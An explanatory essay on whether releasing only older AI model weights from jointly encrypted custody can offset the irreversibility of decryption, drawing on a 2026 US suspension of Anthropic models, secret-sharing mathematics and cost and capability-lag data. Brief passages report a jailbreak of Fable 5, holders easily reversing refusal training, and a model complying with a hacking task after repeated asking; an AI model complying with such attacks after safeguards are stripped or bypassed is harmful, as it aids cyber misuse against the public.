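# Releasing older AI model weights: can fast depreciation make up for irreversibility?

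## Why can a decrypted model not be taken back, and why share one at all?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Few organisations can afford that training, but anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, hold the weights of frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Most other users rent these models by sending requests to a company's computers and getting answers back. A country that depends on this arrangement can lose access through a decision taken abroad. One proposed safeguard is to keep encrypted copies of weights in joint custody and decrypt them under agreed conditions. Nobody can undo a decryption, so this safeguard is permanent in a way that a contract or a subscription is not. The permanence might matter less if the custodians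 released only older weights, which newer models have already overtaken.

### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic, a US developer, launched a model called Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

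The letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. After seeing a demonstration, Anthropic replied that the technique revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, a second government letter let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to a group of "trusted partners", all of them American. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back for users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the department kept the power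 to revoke access.

The episode was short, but it left allies with a lasting concern about relying on AI that others control. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost Fable 5 overnight. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, called AI critical infrastructure and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Nolan (2026) collected his and similar reactions from Finland and Germany in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody for the shutdown but told reporters that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept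 this", as reported in Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). President Macron raised the matter at the G7 summit at Evian and explored a scheme for reaching the best models through trusted partners, but nothing conclusive came of it, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that Washington wanted a model offline for domestic cybersecurity reasons and used export controls because they were the quickest tool available, without considering allies at all. This is the most uncomfortable interpretation for allies because, if it is right, good relations with the supplier's government offer limited protection, and they could lose access without any dispute.

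For years the Commerce Department advised that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown counts three opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the department's website. The firm calls the department's new position novel. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) that the administration had still not published its later framework for AI models, and that outsiders could not tell whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

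Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that the directive left Anthropic's less powerful models running, including Claude Opus 4.8. Foreign users lost the newest tier, and a store of older weights would not have restored it.

### Renting a model and holding its weights

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access only through its own service. Users send text to the developer's machines and get an answer back, so the developer sees the traffic, can change the model from one day to the next, and can refuse a customer. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

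Someone who holds the weights needs none of this cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the advantages in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Holders can run the model privately, without sending data back to its maker. They can adapt it to their own tasks, paying only for computing power, and no provider can change or retire the model they build on. However, they do have to supply the computers.

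Revocability, the ability to take access back after granting it, therefore lets a developer shut out a criminal but also lets a government shut out an ally. A guarantee against being cut off has to limit this ability in some way, because the recipient can lose any access the supplier can withdraw. Contracts and treaties can discourage a supplier from withdrawing access, but handing over the weights makes withdrawal impossible.

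In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, Stauffacher (2026) gives a diplomatic reason for a leading country to share a model. He wants a binding international agreement on the worst AI risks, such as loss of human control and misuse for biological or cyber attacks, and he thinks most countries will refuse to sign if the states that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder". His precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which paired restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology. He adds that much of the Global South thinks the nuclear powers never properly kept that promise, so access to AI would have to be "real, funded, and early".

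That last word is awkward for anyone who proposes releasing only old models. Stauffacher himself proposes different remedies: adapting open-weight models, regional computing centres, and public money for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. His argument supports sharing something valuable, but not necessarily the weights of a closed frontier model.

### How a 3-of-5 lock works

Joint custody relies on threshold decryption, in which the decryption key is split among several parties and a set number of them must act together to unlock the data. The classic method for splitting a key, from *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), divides it into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them can rebuild the key, while any *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it.

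Suppose five countries hold a locked file of weights, and any three together may open it. Someone encrypts the whole file with a single key, which is a large number, and splits only the key among the countries. A toy example with small numbers shows the steps. All the arithmetic is modulo 97, which means that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 97.

Let the key be 42. The person setting up the scheme picks two random numbers, say 17 and 5, and forms the curve

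*f*(*x*) = 42 + 17*x* + 5*x*²

whose value at *x* = 0 is the key. Each country receives one point on the curve: country 1 gets *f*(1) = 64, and countries 2 to 5 get 96, 41, 93 and 58. The organiser then has to destroy the key, the curve and any notes.

Three points fix a curve of this kind completely, so any three countries can work back to its value at zero. For countries 1, 2 and 3 the formula is

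key = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 192 − 288 + 41 = −55,

and −55 is the same as 42 modulo 97. The file opens.

If countries 1 and 2 put their two numbers into the formula without country 3's, they find only that the key equals country 3's number plus one. That number could be anything from 0 to 96, so the key could be too, and each possibility is exactly as likely as it was before they combined their numbers. More computing power does not help, because their two numbers contain no information about the key. A real key is typically 256 bits long, but the same logic applies.

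The guarantee depends on the two coefficients being truly random. Schneier (1992), in *Sharing Secrets Among Friends*, warns that otherwise the scheme is only as good as its random number generator. In a 3-of-5 split with good randomness, three countries can still open the file if the other two lose their shares, and a spy who steals two shares learns nothing. Any three countries can also block a release by refusing, since the remaining two cannot open the file.

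In newer methods, each party does part of the decryption with its own share of the key, and the parties combine only the results, so the full key never exists on one machine. In January, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), put out a call for schemes of this type so that it can build a public collection of reference material, and the third round of preview talks ran in September and October. The mathematics of splitting a key is old and settled, and work on the more elaborate versions is well under way.

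### Where control ends

Before anyone opens the file, the custodians have a good deal of control. They can refresh the shares by adding to the first curve a second random curve whose value at zero is 0, which changes every share but not the key. With 10*x* + 3*x*² as the second curve, the first three countries' shares go from 64, 96 and 41 to 77, 31 and 1, which still give 42. A thief who combined two old shares with one new one would get 2 instead of the key. If three of the five custodians destroy their shares and no copies remain, the locked file becomes permanently unreadable.

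All of this protects the key, but the scheme can't control the plain file that decryption produces. Someone can copy that file to a second disk as fast as the disk can write it. The copy works as well as the original, and copying leaves no trace on the original. Destroying the shares or encrypting the file again afterwards does not affect a plain copy that has already been made.

AISI gives the most useful account of the options developers lose when they publish weights, which it describes as "lost permanently", and the June affair shows why those options matter. Developers can no longer monitor how the model is used. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relied on keeping customer data for 30 days to spot jailbreaks and shut them down, which no developer can do for a model running on somebody else's machines. Developers also can't impose new safeguards. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with extra classifiers,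 programs that screen requests and answers for misuse, but anyone with a downloaded copy can decline such an update. Developers can't ban users either, and they can't withdraw the model, as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 to comply with the directive.

Some protection comes with the weights, chiefly the training that makes a model decline harmful requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers did not need to reverse the training, because the model complied after they asked again a few times.

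AISI is writing about publication to the whole world. Decrypting a model for one government, or for five, is narrower, and that matters somewhat because a careful recipient might keep the file on guarded machines for years. But the suppliers could not make the recipient give it back. If they asked for deletion, they could not verify that every copy was gone. They also would not control the recipient's security, and a single leak from any holder would make the model public. A supplier deciding whether to decrypt should probably treat public release as a likely eventual outcome, even if it is not intended.

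Researchers have designed ways for countries to share a model without anyone holding all of it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey, describes "shared model governance", in which several parties each hold some of the model's parameters, compute jointly on encrypted data, or run the model inside secure chips, so that it works only when all agree. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a further step, in which each participant processes one slice of the model and the slices change over time, so that pieces gathered at different moments do not fit together. Such designs keep the model revocable, which suits partners who want to restrain one another. They suit a country afraid of being cut off less well, because the model stops working when enough of the other participants leave.

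### What anyone has proposed or built

The clearest published plan for jointly held weights is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. Nine founding countries, led by the United States, would together develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. "If technically feasible", they would encrypt the weights, distribute the parts among themselves and unlock them only if two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agreed. A footnote in the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's method.

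Releasing weights would count as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could block a release. It could not stop the other eight founders from opening the lock, however, because any six of them could do so together. This difference seems deliberate, or at least consistent with the purpose of the encryption, which is to stop the United States from taking the system for itself. The encryption is not meant to supply countries that have lost access, and the plan contains no schedule for releasing models as they age.

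The author calls the note work in progress, does not currently plan to pursue that line of research, and has become more hesitant about the whole project since first writing it. A comment under *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* lists an earlier version of the idea, distributing encrypted chunks of weights among founding members, as one of several ways to limit the spread of the technology.

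The closest commercial parallel involves ordinary software. According to Techzine's *Microsoft invests heavily in Europe due to Trump*, Microsoft promised to store backup copies of its source code in a secure repository in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if it ever had to suspend its services. A year later, Microsoft's *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026) reported that the company had written into its contracts with European governments a duty to fight suspension orders in court, and had signed up a partner to keep services going in a crisis. It does not mention the repository. Still, the Swiss arrangement has the two features needed here, a copy out of the supplier's reach and a stated event that entitles others to use it. Microsoft could also go on improving its source code after a release, while the partners' copy fell behind.

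### The argument for releasing only older weights

No single published work seems to make the full case. The argument below combines points from writing on weight security, open-weight models, export controls and the spread of AI capabilities.

1. Released weights age. The recipient's file stays as it was on the day of decryption, while developers elsewhere bring out better and cheaper models.
2. Ageing removes most of the weights' strategic value. Much of what makes them worth guarding is the lead they give over everyone else, and rivals close that lead, at present within months on some measures.
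3. If the custodians decrypt only weights that are already old, then what they can never take back is something they have little reason to want back. Permanence becomes a tolerable price for a guarantee that no supplier can revoke.

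## What makes a model's weights lose value?

A model's weights do not wear out, so they lose value only when better or cheaper alternatives become available. Weights are worth no more to their holder than their replacement cost, which is what the holder would have to pay to get equal capability another way.

Replacement cost falls when someone publishes an equally good model for anyone to download, or when training an equal model gets cheaper. It also falls when a newer model does the same work at a lower running cost, because the old weights are then more expensive to use. A free download can cut replacement cost to almost nothing almost immediately, while cheaper training and running lower it over months.

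What makes a model's weights lose value depends on who would use them. A company in California can replace an old model by renting a newer one. A government that fears losing access to rented models should consider only replacements that nobody can withdraw, such as an open-weight model or one it trains itself.

A supplier that decrypts weights for others keeps its own copy, so it loses only the weights' relative value, the part of their worth that comes from being ahead of others. A model that everybody has can still be very useful, as a spreadsheet is, but it has no relative value. The case for releasing older weights depends on their relative value falling quickly. The models can remain useful, and recipients would gain little from them otherwise.

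### How a leader stays ahead while capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of the process. A developer spends an amount of money, *i*, on computing power for training. Hardware turns the money into a number of calculations, and training methods turn the calculations into a model with some level of performance, *p*. Combining the two steps gives

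*p* = *f*(*i*).

AI chips roughly doubled the calculations they delivered per dollar every two years between 2006 and 2021, and researchers keep finding algorithms that get more out of each calculation. The investment needed to reach a given level of performance therefore falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Their example is an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance achievable with a given investment also rises, which they call the performance effect.

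They then imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget, and follow one capability as it passes from the first to the last. Their example has no numbers, but adding some makes it easier to follow. Suppose that each tenfold increase in either spending or efficiency adds one point of performance. Such a logarithmic rule is realistic, since Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training computation. Suppose also that efficiency improves a hundredfold in each period.

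| Period | Leader, spending $1 billion | Company, spending $10 million | Small group, spending $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 15 | 13 | 11 |

Suppose a valuable skill requires 11 points. The leader reaches that level in period 1, the company in period 2 and the small group in period 3. Over those periods, the cost of training a substitute for the leader's period-1 model falls from $1 billion to $10 million and then to $100,000. Yet the leader stays two points ahead of the company in every period, because the improvement that lets the company catch up with the old model also gives the leader a new one.

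By the same rule, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget has to wait for efficiency to improve a hundredfold. That takes two years if efficiency improves tenfold a year, and about a year and a half if it improves twentyfold.

Constant budgets are the least realistic part of the example, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge. According to *Trends in AI*, a set of regularly updated estimates from the research group Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Some of that money pays for serving customers, but a leader that quadruples its training budget every year gains an extra 0.6 points a year over a follower whose budget stays flat. Leaders also keep many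 of their algorithmic discoveries to themselves.

This is the main reason to think a supplier could release old weights and keep its lead. The lead comes from the budget, chips and know-how that produce the next model, and releasing old weights gives away little of these. But Pilz and colleagues also warn that publishing weights spreads a capability at once, because recipients no longer have to wait for training to become affordable. In the table, publishing the 11-point model in period 1 gives it to the small group two periods before they could train it themselves. Publishing it in period 3 gives them a model they could by then train for $100,000.

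The pattern changes for tasks where extra performance stops being useful. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement would be worth almost nothing. Suppose a task in the table has a ceiling at 13 points. The leader reaches it in period 2 and gains nothing afterwards, the company reaches it in period 3, and the small group in period 4. An old model for such a task has no relative value left but does the job as well as the newest one, so it is close to the ideal case for sharing.

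In algorithmic trading, lawsuits and other contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, the reward goes to whoever beats the opponent. Pilz and colleagues note that a very small lead can earn a very large return. A model therefore loses most of its value in such a contest as soon as a better one appears, however much it would cost to train again. The supplier then gives up little by releasing it, and the recipient gains little.

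Winner-takes-all markets are a separate case. A company that is first with the best model can build it into products that customers find hard to leave, as Google did when it put its chatbot into its search engine and office software. It can also use early profits to reach a scale that rivals can't afford. Either way, it may stay dominant after its performance lead has gone. This advantage comes from its customers and data centres, so releasing old weights would barely reduce it, whatever their age.

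Value can also hold steady and then collapse. Some skills appear over a narrow range of performance, and only the leader has them until a rival crosses that range. The leader's weights might keep nearly all their relative value for a year, then lose it the week a competitor releases a model with the same skills.

### The falling cost of running a model

Running a model costs money every time someone uses it, whereas training happens once. The best-known recent estimate of how fast running costs fall is in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarises a longer Epoch AI report. Epoch tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks over three years, covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, which means it halved about every 3.2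 months (log 2 / log 13 = 0.27 years).

The main example is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question. Epoch puts the fall in price at 725-fold.

That is far steeper than the average fall of 13-fold a year, which compounds to only 47-fold over 18 months. The exam example works out at roughly 80-fold a year, partly because prices drop fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level until competitors arrive. If the rate slows smoothly between those two points, the price falls about 38-fold in the first year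 and 9-fold in the second. Much of the loss of value through this route would then happen within a year of a model's release.

Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than it seems, partly because new frontier models are better than older ones and also cheaper to run at the older models' level of performance. For example, a ministry that needed answers to 100 million GPQA-type questions each year would pay $30 million at o3's price and $40,000 at Luna's. Even if it held o3's weights, it would rent Luna instead.

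But this comparison overstates how quickly old weights lose value. Epoch's figures mostly measure what users pay, while someone who holds the weights pays for chips and electricity without the developer's margin. Nils Lehr, an early commenter on the post, added that investors are subsidising AI companies' losses, so some of the fall in price may not reflect cheaper technology. Better chips also make old models cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The paper then looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on margins, and divided out the falling price of hardware. That left a fall of about 3-fold a year, which it attributes to better algorithms. A recipient running old weights on its own machines would fall behind at closer to 3-fold a year, or perhaps more slowly, since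 some of the algorithmic gains come from software that also speeds up old models.

No single rate fits every task, or even every way of measuring the same task:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, all five benchmarks | 13-fold | 3.2 months |
| Roodman and Bye, mathematics | 16- to 19-fold | about 3 months |
| Roodman and Bye, games | 7- to 10-fold | about 4 months |
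| Roodman and Bye, a level just reached | 75-fold | 1.9 months |
| Roodman and Bye, the same level two years on | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |
| *The Price of Progress*, a given benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 months |

Costs also fall in jumps, when new models launch. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that the cost on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A custodian who had assumed a smooth 13-fold decline would have written off a model that was still good at mathematics too early. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* gave an older estimate of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone.

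*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of 21,024 posted prices, is the most serious challenge to the fast figures. It estimated each model's capability from benchmark scores and found that the price per token (the short piece of text by which companies bill) at constant capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, or by half every 16 months. The uncertainty range for the annual decline is roughly 10% to 59%. The price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. The data also do not establish a decline in the price of a completed task.

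The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Epoch follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu measures list prices across the whole market, including many models that no careful buyer would choose. Zhu's figures for completed tasks cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so Zhu says they can't test Epoch's estimate. Epoch's measure is more relevant here because replacement cost depends on the cheapest adequate substitute.

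Zhu's work gives a reason to distrust any rate estimated from benchmarks. Six of the nine long-running benchmarks that Zhu could check showed patterns consistent with newer models having seen the questions in training. A cheap model that matches another model's score because it memorised some of the questions is not a real substitute for it. Leaving out the suspect benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models, but under some methods it greatly slowed the estimated fall in price.

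Zhu also finds that the posted price of a given model falls by only about 7% a year. An old model loses value because sellers launch a better one at a similar price, so the old one is no longer a sensible purchase.

Falling running costs and free downloads also reinforce each other. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on four measures of performance. On those measures, anyone with such a card could run the equivalent of a year-old frontier model at home. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability.

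### The falling cost of training an equal model

Training costs matter most when nobody has published a substitute. They can fall from one model to the next while running costs rise. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from December 2025, Scher compares two models from the Chinese Qwen family released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the computation to train and did better on tests. It cost more to run because its price per token was similar and its answers were much longer.

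Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, provide one of the more careful estimates for training. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability by linking 38 benchmarks, and then assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the computation used to train it and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since the models of one generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. That gave *k* = 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To keep *C* constant while *b* rises, *F* has to shrink each year by a factor of

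exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

So the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. But the value of *k* is based on only twelve models, and the three Llama generations yield different values, so the range is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

Scher estimates how fast the smallest amount of training needed to reach a level of capability falls once somebody has reached it. This is a slightly different question, and probably a better one for estimating replacement cost. Unlike pioneers, latecomers know that the capability is possible and can train on text written by the leading models. Ho and colleagues left models trained on such text out of their main estimate, but Scher includes them and finds that the training needed falls 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages. Allowing for other evidence, Scher's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance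 that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

A critic in the comments thought the method exaggerated the speed, because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks and because newer "reasoning" models shift some of the computation from training to use. The critic agreed that the older standard figure of 3-fold was too low as an estimate of how fast developers catch up.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports published estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a model cost $100 million to train, the upper figure in press reports about GPT-4, an equal model two years later would cost about $11 million at 3-fold a year, $2.8 million at 6-fold and $28,000 at 60-fold, before counting any savings from cheaper hardware. These figures exclude the costs of salaries, data and failed experiments, which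 can be large.

A government could afford any of these amounts, so for a country worried about a cut-off, having the engineers matters more than which estimate is right. The researchers' disagreement matters more to a supplier worried about criminals, because few criminal groups could spend $11 million on a training run, but many could spend $28,000.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to doubt the lowest figure, because it finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. An earlier study had put algorithmic progress at 22,000-fold over a decade, but for very small training runs the gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period. Most of the measured progress came from the move to the transformer, the architecture that today's language models use, and this change helps most in large runs. A rate measured on big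 developers' models may therefore overstate how quickly capabilities come within reach of people with little computing power.

### What a thief would get

Theft is a useful test of these ideas because a thief has to consider what the weights would add to what is already available. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that most of the financial motives are weak. He thinks a stolen frontier model would add little value if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, though another state might pay $100 million or more for it. Selling public access wouldn't be profitable either, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. The weights also reveal the model's architecture but few of the methods used to produce it. The post offers reasoning but no data, and Banerjee says he dictated it in seven minutes and spent an hour polishing it.

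The data mostly support him on the size of the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, so a buyer of stolen frontier weights would be paying for about four months' advantage. The early price premium that Roodman and Bye describe suggests that this advantage is worth something. The argument is stronger for older weights, because the stolen model offers no head start once a free model has matched it at the tasks the buyer cares about.

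All of this concerns relative value. Banerjee compares the stolen model with the free alternative, and the difference between them can be small whether both are harmless or both are dangerous. His own exceptions show why this comparison is limited. A thief could strip out the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development, and the danger would then depend on what the model can do, whether or not a better one exists. If an equally capable open model is already in circulation, the theft may add little harm, but only because people could already use the open model to do the same harm.

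His other exception is a model that its developer uses internally and has not released. If such a model made AI research five times faster, a country that stole it could catch up with the leaders or overtake them, and comparisons with public models would not show this. The research would also outlast the model's advantage, as may other things people build with weights while they are new. That favours a delay before any release, so that the supplier has the most valuable months to itself.

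Banerjee's reasoning poses a problem for the proposal to share old weights with allies. An ally faces the same replacement cost as a thief, so if a free download makes the weights hardly worth stealing, sharing them also gives the ally little, unless it has some reason not to use the download.

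## How soon does a downloadable model match the best closed one?

The matching lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. Several groups have measured it since 2025, and most of their estimates fall between three and ten months. Much of the spread comes from differences in what they tested and how they counted, so a custodian who wants to rely on one of these figures needs to know how it was measured.

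### A single score for general ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI used it to compare the record score among closed models over time with the record among open-weight models. Since January 2023, open-weight models had taken an average of 3.5 months to match the closed record, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's headline rounded this to three months. The open-weight record was 7 points lower on average, with an interval of 0 to 14.

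The lag varied widely around that average. No downloadable model matched GPT-4 for about 14 months, until DeepSeek-V2, which Epoch counted as a match only because its score was one point lower and within the margin of error. In the summer of 2024, the lag disappeared for seven weeks because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

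Epoch AI used a different method in its May 2026 update. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag for that day was the number of days since that date. Epoch's four-month figure is the average of these lags, and the average gap in score was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11).

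The "significantly better" test is generous to open models. Epoch re-estimated the whole index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. If Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would have been six months.

Kimi K2.6 shows how much this choice can change the measured lag. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released it on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.60. The highest closed score before mid-November 2025 seems to be GPT-5 Pro's 150.21. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed K2.6's level on 18 November with 153.45, so the lag is 153 days, or five months. Two possible earlier matches, Grok 4 Heavy from July 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think from August, have no score in Epoch's table. If either would have scored 151.60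 or more, the lag would be about nine months.

The lag is also uncertain because K2.6's error bars run from 148.44 to 159.28. If the true score were at the bottom of that range, the first closed model to beat it would be GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the lag would be 8.4 months. If it were at the top, K2.6 would have been ahead of every closed model in the table when it was released, and GPT-5.5 Pro would have overtaken it three days later.

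This range, from nothing to more than eight months, overstates the uncertainty. Both scores come from the same calculation, so they share much of their error, and Gemini 3 Pro's interval (150.79 to 161.36) extends upwards in the same way. Epoch therefore compares two models within the same resample. The 5% rule can still change the estimated lag a lot. If K2.6 counts as matching GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.19 in December, the closed models were not clearly ahead until 5 February 2026, and the lag falls to 74 days.

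No fixed rate converts a gap in points into months. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 6 points a year among other models. An 8-point gap therefore equals about seven months at the faster pace and sixteen at the slower one. Both are well above the headline figure of four months, partly because Epoch counted near-ties as matches when it measured months but not when it measured points.

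The pace has also changed since then. GPT-5.5 Pro led Epoch's table in the spring with 159, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At that rate, the frontier advances 8 points in under four months. But comparisons between editions of the index are rough because new results shift old scores. Epoch described OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 as about 7 points apart in October 2025, and by May 2026 its table had them less than 3 points apart.

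### Public tests flatter open models

Zhu's worry that models have seen benchmark questions in training applies most to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions are not openly available, to estimate how much this matters.

For each benchmark, the study sets thresholds, usually every five percentage points. It then measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Based on about 110 crossings, the study puts the current lag at 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. On both, the lag was shortest around R1's release and has grown since.

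Two completely separate sets of tests agree on the trend, which makes it more believable, but several flaws probably inflate the private figure:

- OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems.
- The questions in the ARC-AGI puzzles pass through closed developers' own servers during testing, so they could leak.
- To protect private questions, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may serve a slightly broken version.
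- The first model across a threshold has often had a lucky run, and testers usually try more closed models, so closed models get more chances to be lucky.

Coverage is also thin. A commenter noted that METR, an evaluator whose test of long tasks is among the private benchmarks, had last examined a Chinese model in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 decided which crossings were sound enough to count, and the humans overruled it only to include crossings it had rejected. However, the post speculates that the lag is even longer on real work than on private tests, because the big closed developers see more of how customers use their models and care less about benchmark scores.

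The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided the hosting problem by downloading the weights of the model it tested, GLM-5.2, and running them on its own cloud servers. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and rates its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, in December 2025.

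CAISI scores models much as examiners score students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models on 15 benchmarks to find the abilities that best explain the results. On its published scale, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it ten times out of eleven.

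How GLM-5.2 compares with closed models depends heavily on the test. Z.ai put its coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished software test, it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. The table compares GLM-5.2 with two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
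|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME (school competition mathematics) | Yes | 98.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 91.4 | 92.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Yes | 75.3 | 89.6 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | No | 41.7 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| CTF Archive (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 39.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench (building working attacks) | Yes | 21.4 | 57.2 | 40.7 |

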